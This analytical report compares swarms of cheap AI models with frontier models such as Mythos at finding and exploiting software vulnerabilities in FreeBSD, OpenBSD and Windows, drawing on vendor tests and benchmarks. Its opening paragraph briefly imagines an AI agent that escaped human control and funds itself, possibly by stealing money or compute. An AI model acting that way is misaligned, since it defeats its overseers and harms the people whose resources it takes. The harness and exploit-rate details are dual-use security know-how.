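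An agent that escaped human control and had to earn money honestly would also face competition. Companies could run the same open-weight model, or a better closed one, and offer the same services, so the agent would have little to sell that others couldn't provide more cheaply. Falling token prices would reduce its costs, but they would also reduce what customers pay for its work. This argument hardly applies to agents that steal money or computing power, since they don't need paying customers. It also doesn't cover agents whose owners pay for them, as careless users usually do, because those agents can run at a loss for as long as the owners keep paying.

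## Finding software vulnerabilities with many cheap models or one frontier model

Searching for software vulnerabilities allows the most direct comparison so far between many cheap agents and one frontier agent. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to crash a program or take it over. Agents can read different files at the same time without talking to each other, and a flaw is worth the same whichever agent finds it. There is also a nearly exact test for many flaws. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program as soon as it misuses memory, so an agent can prove that it found a memory flaw by causing the crash.

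In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues) reported that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and another that had been in FreeBSD, a related system, for 17. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could repair important software first. That restriction makes less sense if cheap models can find the same flaws, and several companies set out to test whether they can. Nearly all of these companies sell security products, and Anthropic sells models, so both have a commercial interest in the results.

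Mythos Preview's results came from many runs. Its harness had the model rank each file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then gave separate agents different files, starting with the highest-ranked. Another agent reviewed the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

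### Four stages of the search

A search has up to four stages, and quantity helps with some more than others.

An agent first has to choose where to look, though many cheap agents can skip this step by reading all the code. It then has to recognise the flaw, and adding more agents doesn't help if the flaw is too hard for the model to recognise. Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, which takes little work when a crash proves it but much more when an expert has to read the report. Finally, an attacker has to exploit the flaw, which can be a long task whose steps depend on one another.

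### Small models shown the right code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested only whether models could recognize a flaw in code they were shown. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. He showed eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, only the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He also told them where the function's data came from. Each model got one request and no tools.

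All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it combines several weaknesses that do little or no harm separately. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B reported that the code was secure.

After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort tested the models on both the vulnerable and repaired versions, three times each. The table shows the six models with complete results, along with Fort's grades for their answers on OpenBSD.

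| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |

Three of these models reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one, so their reports on this function are not evidence of a flaw. In the formula for false acceptances, t equals f, which leaves the odds unchanged.

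Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. He argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" who search everything will find more bugs than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Whether this is true depends partly on how well the strong model can choose which files to read. Suppose a strong model recognises 90% of the flaws in the files it reads, but its owner can afford to run it on only a tenth of them, while a weak model recognises 20% and reads every file. If the flaws are spread evenly, the strong model finds 9% of them and the weak one finds 20%. But if the strong model can pick out the tenth of the files that contains half the flaws, it finds 45%.

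Anthropic ran its frontier model a thousand times on OpenBSD, giving each run a file to search, so the comparison with a lone detective doesn't fit here either. Cheap models have an advantage over that approach only if the money saved pays for enough extra searching to make up for what each of their runs misses.

### The same flaws without the hints

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave the models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of three frontier models of the time (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that Semgrep counts as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). Semgrep simply asked them to find the vulnerability, first giving them the whole file and then only the relevant function, eight times each.

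No model fully and correctly explained either flaw when given the whole file. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs. Qwen did about as well on OpenBSD in one run.

Semgrep concludes that none of the models found the flaws reliably from the single function either. Its detailed results for FreeBSD are better than this suggests, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified an important part of the mechanism in all eight runs and missed only the details required for the top grade. The OpenBSD results do support the conclusion, as Opus and Qwen each described the whole flaw once in eight runs and Gemini missed it every time.

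Hints explain much of the difference between the two companies' results. Fort told the models that the length of the FreeBSD data came from the network, which is close to saying what is wrong with the code. In the OpenBSD prompt, he told them to consider the kind of arithmetic error the flaw depends on. DeepSeek R1, which was in both tests, recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all of Fort's runs but in only about half of Semgrep's runs on the same function, although three of Semgrep's eight runs returned no answer. Semgrep also graded differently, requiring the right flaw to be the model's main finding.

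Fort acknowledges the hints and replies that a good harness would supply this kind of context. That is reasonable for some hints but not others. A harness can automatically identify which data comes from the network, and it can prompt the models to check every file for common errors. But it can't determine which error to mention for a given function, so it would have to mention all of them, which gives the models more chances to raise false alarms.

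*Will It Mythos?*, an independent benchmark of nine flaws that Mythos had found, gives models an intermediate amount of help. They are told which file to examine, as they would be in any scan that covers every file, but not what to look for. The author ran each model once per flaw and reports that all did worse than expected.

### Searching a whole codebase with cheap models

Fort then ran a search, described in *System Over Model*, that did not depend on knowing the answer. The harness sends every file through three stages. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. Next, the harness prompts a model to look for flaws, using worked examples of common memory errors. Finally, a model reviews the findings over several rounds to filter out false alarms, and it can search the rest of the code.

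With this harness, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120b each found the FreeBSD flaw from the whole file in three of three runs, and GPT-OSS-20b found it in two. With Semgrep's plain prompt, GPT-5.4 had only two partial successes in eight runs. A better harness let small open-weight models do better on this flaw than frontier models did with a plain prompt. However, the worked examples cover the same broad type of error as the FreeBSD flaw, and Fort wrote them after Anthropic had published the flaw.

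New discoveries are stronger evidence. Fort ran the harness with GPT-5.4 nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), about 35,000 files. The scan took ten hours. All the work that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings passed the filter. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. FreeBSD's developers confirmed at least one bug and were still assessing how serious the memory error was.

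GPT-5.4 nano is a closed model, but open-weight models also recognised the 26-year-old error when Fort gave them the same file. It is unclear which models helped confirm the findings, because Fort doesn't name the coding assistants he used for the final review. If those assistants ran on frontier models, the cheap models read the code and a frontier model helped decide which findings were real. Fort also expects this simple harness to miss most of the flaws AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and he doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

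False alarms are the main drawback of scanning every file. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of FreeBSD's files would produce 350 false alarms. *System Over Model, Tested*, whose author sells a course on this kind of work, repeated the search on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough to run on a home graphics card. Both seemed to miss the known flaw. Gemma 4 31B then found it in all 17 repeat scans of that file, so the miss was bad luck that retries could fix.

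More runs did not remove the false findings. Gemma's first search left 30 findings, and the author read them all and found only one real defect, which wasn't the known flaw. In an extra stage, the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, which reduced the list to five. When given the known flaw separately, the model kept it five times out of five. Everything cost about $12, not counting the author's time.

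Hacktron, another vendor, ran eight closed models in its own harness on a program that controls logins, and counted how often they found two flaws it already knew about. Opus 4.6 found one of them in all seven runs, at about $79 per run. GPT-5.4 nano found the same flaw in one of ten runs, at $2.80 per run. At that rate, 20 nano runs would cost $56 and have an 88% chance of finding it. But that estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one success in ten runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, never found the flaw in ten runs.

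The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the findings. A nano run produced about 78 possible flaws and an Opus run about 260, so 20 nano runs would produce around 1,560, although many would be duplicates. Hacktron did not measure how many were false. The possible flaws were in the logic of a login system, and flaws of that kind cannot be confirmed by a crash. If checking each distinct finding cost $1, the review could easily cost more than the $23 saved on tokens.

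Other harnesses have also made it cheap to search large projects. *Revelio* (2026) reports 19 previously unknown memory flaws in seven codebases for about $300. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests ten cheap models, half of them open-weight, on real flaws that AI systems had found earlier. It includes no frontier model, so its results don't show how many cheap runs would replace a frontier run.

### Publicly credited vulnerabilities

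AISLE answers its critics by pointing to its commercial record. When a project confirms a vulnerability, it usually publishes a notice with an official number and the name of whoever reported it. Fort counts these credits in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. In FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic had three each over the same period. In OpenSSL's April 2026 release, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one, for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE had more than 200 credits altogether.

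The projects' own developers confirmed that these flaws are real, which makes them much better evidence than answers about isolated code. AISLE found its three FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had finished its work there, so Mythos had probably missed them.

But credits depend on where and for how long each company looked, and on how quickly the projects published the results. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that fewer than 1% of Mythos's findings had been fully patched, so most of its record was not yet public. Fort compares about eight months of AISLE's reports of flaws in the download tool curl with the result of one Mythos scan. Mythos did far better on Firefox than on curl. According to Hacktron, it found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox when Anthropic worked with Mozilla. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* argues that AISLE's research shouldn't change anyone's estimate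 of what Mythos can do.

The vulnerabilities credited to AISLE don't show that weak models can substitute for a frontier model, because its production system has not relied only on weak models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort writes that AISLE used a range of models for this work, including Anthropic's, and that the best one varied by task. AISLE calls the system "multi-model" and says it matched Mythos in FreeBSD with far cheaper models. Fort later described the models as "widely available or open-source-derived" and said some can run on a customer's own hardware. Neither Fort nor AISLE specifies which model found which flaw. AISLE found important vulnerabilities without Mythos, but some of the widely available models it used may have been frontier models at the time.

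SRLabs, a security consultancy, tested models that run on local machines and found their results "almost" comparable to those of frontier models, but only with the right harness. The local models worked best together with frontier models, as they may at AISLE.

### Later comparisons on the same code

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 model configurations in one harness that searched real source code for vulnerabilities. On its measure of yield per run, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 60.5, the open-weight GLM-5.3 57.0 and GPT-5.5 54.0. A cheap open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had the lowest share of false security reports (5.5%).

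Semgrep's second test, described in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), covered only one kind of flaw, which lets users open records that belong to someone else. The test used four codebases with 144 such flaws that people had confirmed. The table gives the share of these flaws that each model found and the share of its reports that were correct.

| Model | Weights | Flaws found | Reports that were right | Cost per run |
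|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 29.4% | 83.3% | $2.84 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 21.8% | 76.5% | $8.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | Closed | 13.9% | 80.0% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 found more of these flaws than Mythos, but this is weak evidence about the models themselves because Mythos was tested differently. It ran in Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws. The harness alone can greatly change how many flaws a model finds. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many in its best harness as in its worst.

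The other rows offer a fairer comparison, and the closed models do better in them. Luna and Terra found more flaws than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 and cost less. DeepSeek V4 Flash is the only open-weight model in the table with a large price advantage. One Opus 5 run found about 55 flaws and cost as much as 130 DeepSeek runs, each of which would find about ten. DeepSeek could match Opus 5 only if further runs found new flaws rather than the same ten, and single runs can't show whether they would.

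Open-weight models did much worse when they had to prove that a flaw was real. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives agents up to 90 minutes to write an input that triggers a flaw in complex software such as V8. The open-weight models solved fewer than 4% of the tasks. Their attempts were the cheapest, but so few succeeded that they cost the most per solved task. GLM-5 cost more than $450 for each V8 task it solved, while GPT-5.5 averaged about $19 per solved task across the whole benchmark.

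The open-weight models may have failed partly because they stopped early. They used the full 90 minutes on only 4.6% of tasks, compared with 23.3% for closed models, and a harness could make them continue. But their failed attempts were also rarely close. Only 0.4% of their failed inputs crashed the program in the wrong place or the wrong way, compared with 6.5% for the closed models. Open-weight models released since then may do better on both measures.

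### Whether spending or intelligence sets the limit

Two writers drew opposite lessons from Mythos about what more attempts can achieve. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig argues that to protect a system, its owner has to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. The title refers to cryptocurrencies that reward whoever does the most computation. Breunig cites AISI's test of Mythos on The Last Ones, where an attempt cost about $12,500 and models kept making progress up to the token limit.

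Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, rejects the comparison between finding bugs and solving cryptocurrency puzzles. Enough computation will eventually solve a puzzle, but he argues that running a model repeatedly stops helping once the runs have covered every useful line of thought it can produce. After that, finding more bugs takes a more intelligent model. In the case of the OpenBSD flaw, he says that a weak model may report the separate weaknesses because they resemble familiar bugs, but that however long it runs, it will never understand that together they cause a crash.

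In one of Semgrep's runs, DeepSeek R1 fit that description. It mentioned every component of the OpenBSD flaw and then concluded that the code was safe. GPT-OSS-120b's top grade in Fort's test is evidence against Sanfilippo's claim, but it came from one answer to a prompt that pointed to the hardest step. Sanfilippo tried the same model and was not convinced, but he doesn't say how many times he ran it. "Never" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, because it can't rule out a very low success rate.

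*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tests the disagreement more directly. Seven models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel without being told about any particular flaw. They worked from the compiled program, which is much harder to read than source code, and each could write three million tokens per part. OpenAI's Sol found 116 different bugs, Anthropic's Opus 56 and Grok 25, while the three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each. If none of their bugs overlapped, those three would have found 51 together, which Sol matched in its first million tokens per part.

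For at least one of the weaker models, extra tokens also quickly became less useful. Grok found 18 bugs with its first million tokens per part, 6 more with the second and 1 more with the third. If that pattern continued, Grok would not come near Sol's total on any budget. Sol found 65 more bugs after its first million, so extra spending still helped the stronger model. These results support Sanfilippo's view that there is a limit and Breunig's view that spending more is worthwhile below it.

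The test gave each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. DeepSeek had the lowest cost per bug, at $11, while Sol's first 51 bugs cost about $29 each, so an owner who wants a few bugs cheaply should choose DeepSeek. The $1,500 spent on Sol's first 51 bugs would buy 136 at DeepSeek's rate, but only if DeepSeek kept finding new bugs at the same cost, and it found no more than 19 with its whole budget.

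The results also give little support to the idea that agents find more bugs by inspecting more code. Across the 84 searches, the number of bugs an agent found had almost no correlation with the number of functions it inspected (−0.04) and a weak positive correlation with the number of times it ran the software (0.29). Wide coverage may matter more on source code, where a harness can give the model one readable file after another. That could also explain why small models did so well there. A model called Luna had the highest yield in the October comparison of harnesses but came last on the Windows kernel, with four bugs.

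The gap between Mythos and other models is widest for exploitation. Cloudflare ran other frontier models in the same harness as Mythos and found that they detected a fair number of the same bugs, but Mythos could also prove by itself that a bug was exploitable. Carlini and colleagues tested models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and report that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos 181 times. If both made the same number of attempts, it would take a hundred or more Opus runs to match one Mythos run. On a broader set of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Mythos gained full control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, also never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench.

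Fort concedes that AISLE does not match Mythos at building exploits, but he argues that defenders seldom need exploits because they can fix a flaw without one. A cheap model that finds flaws but can't exploit them is therefore more useful to defenders than to attackers, unless the attackers can build the exploits themselves.
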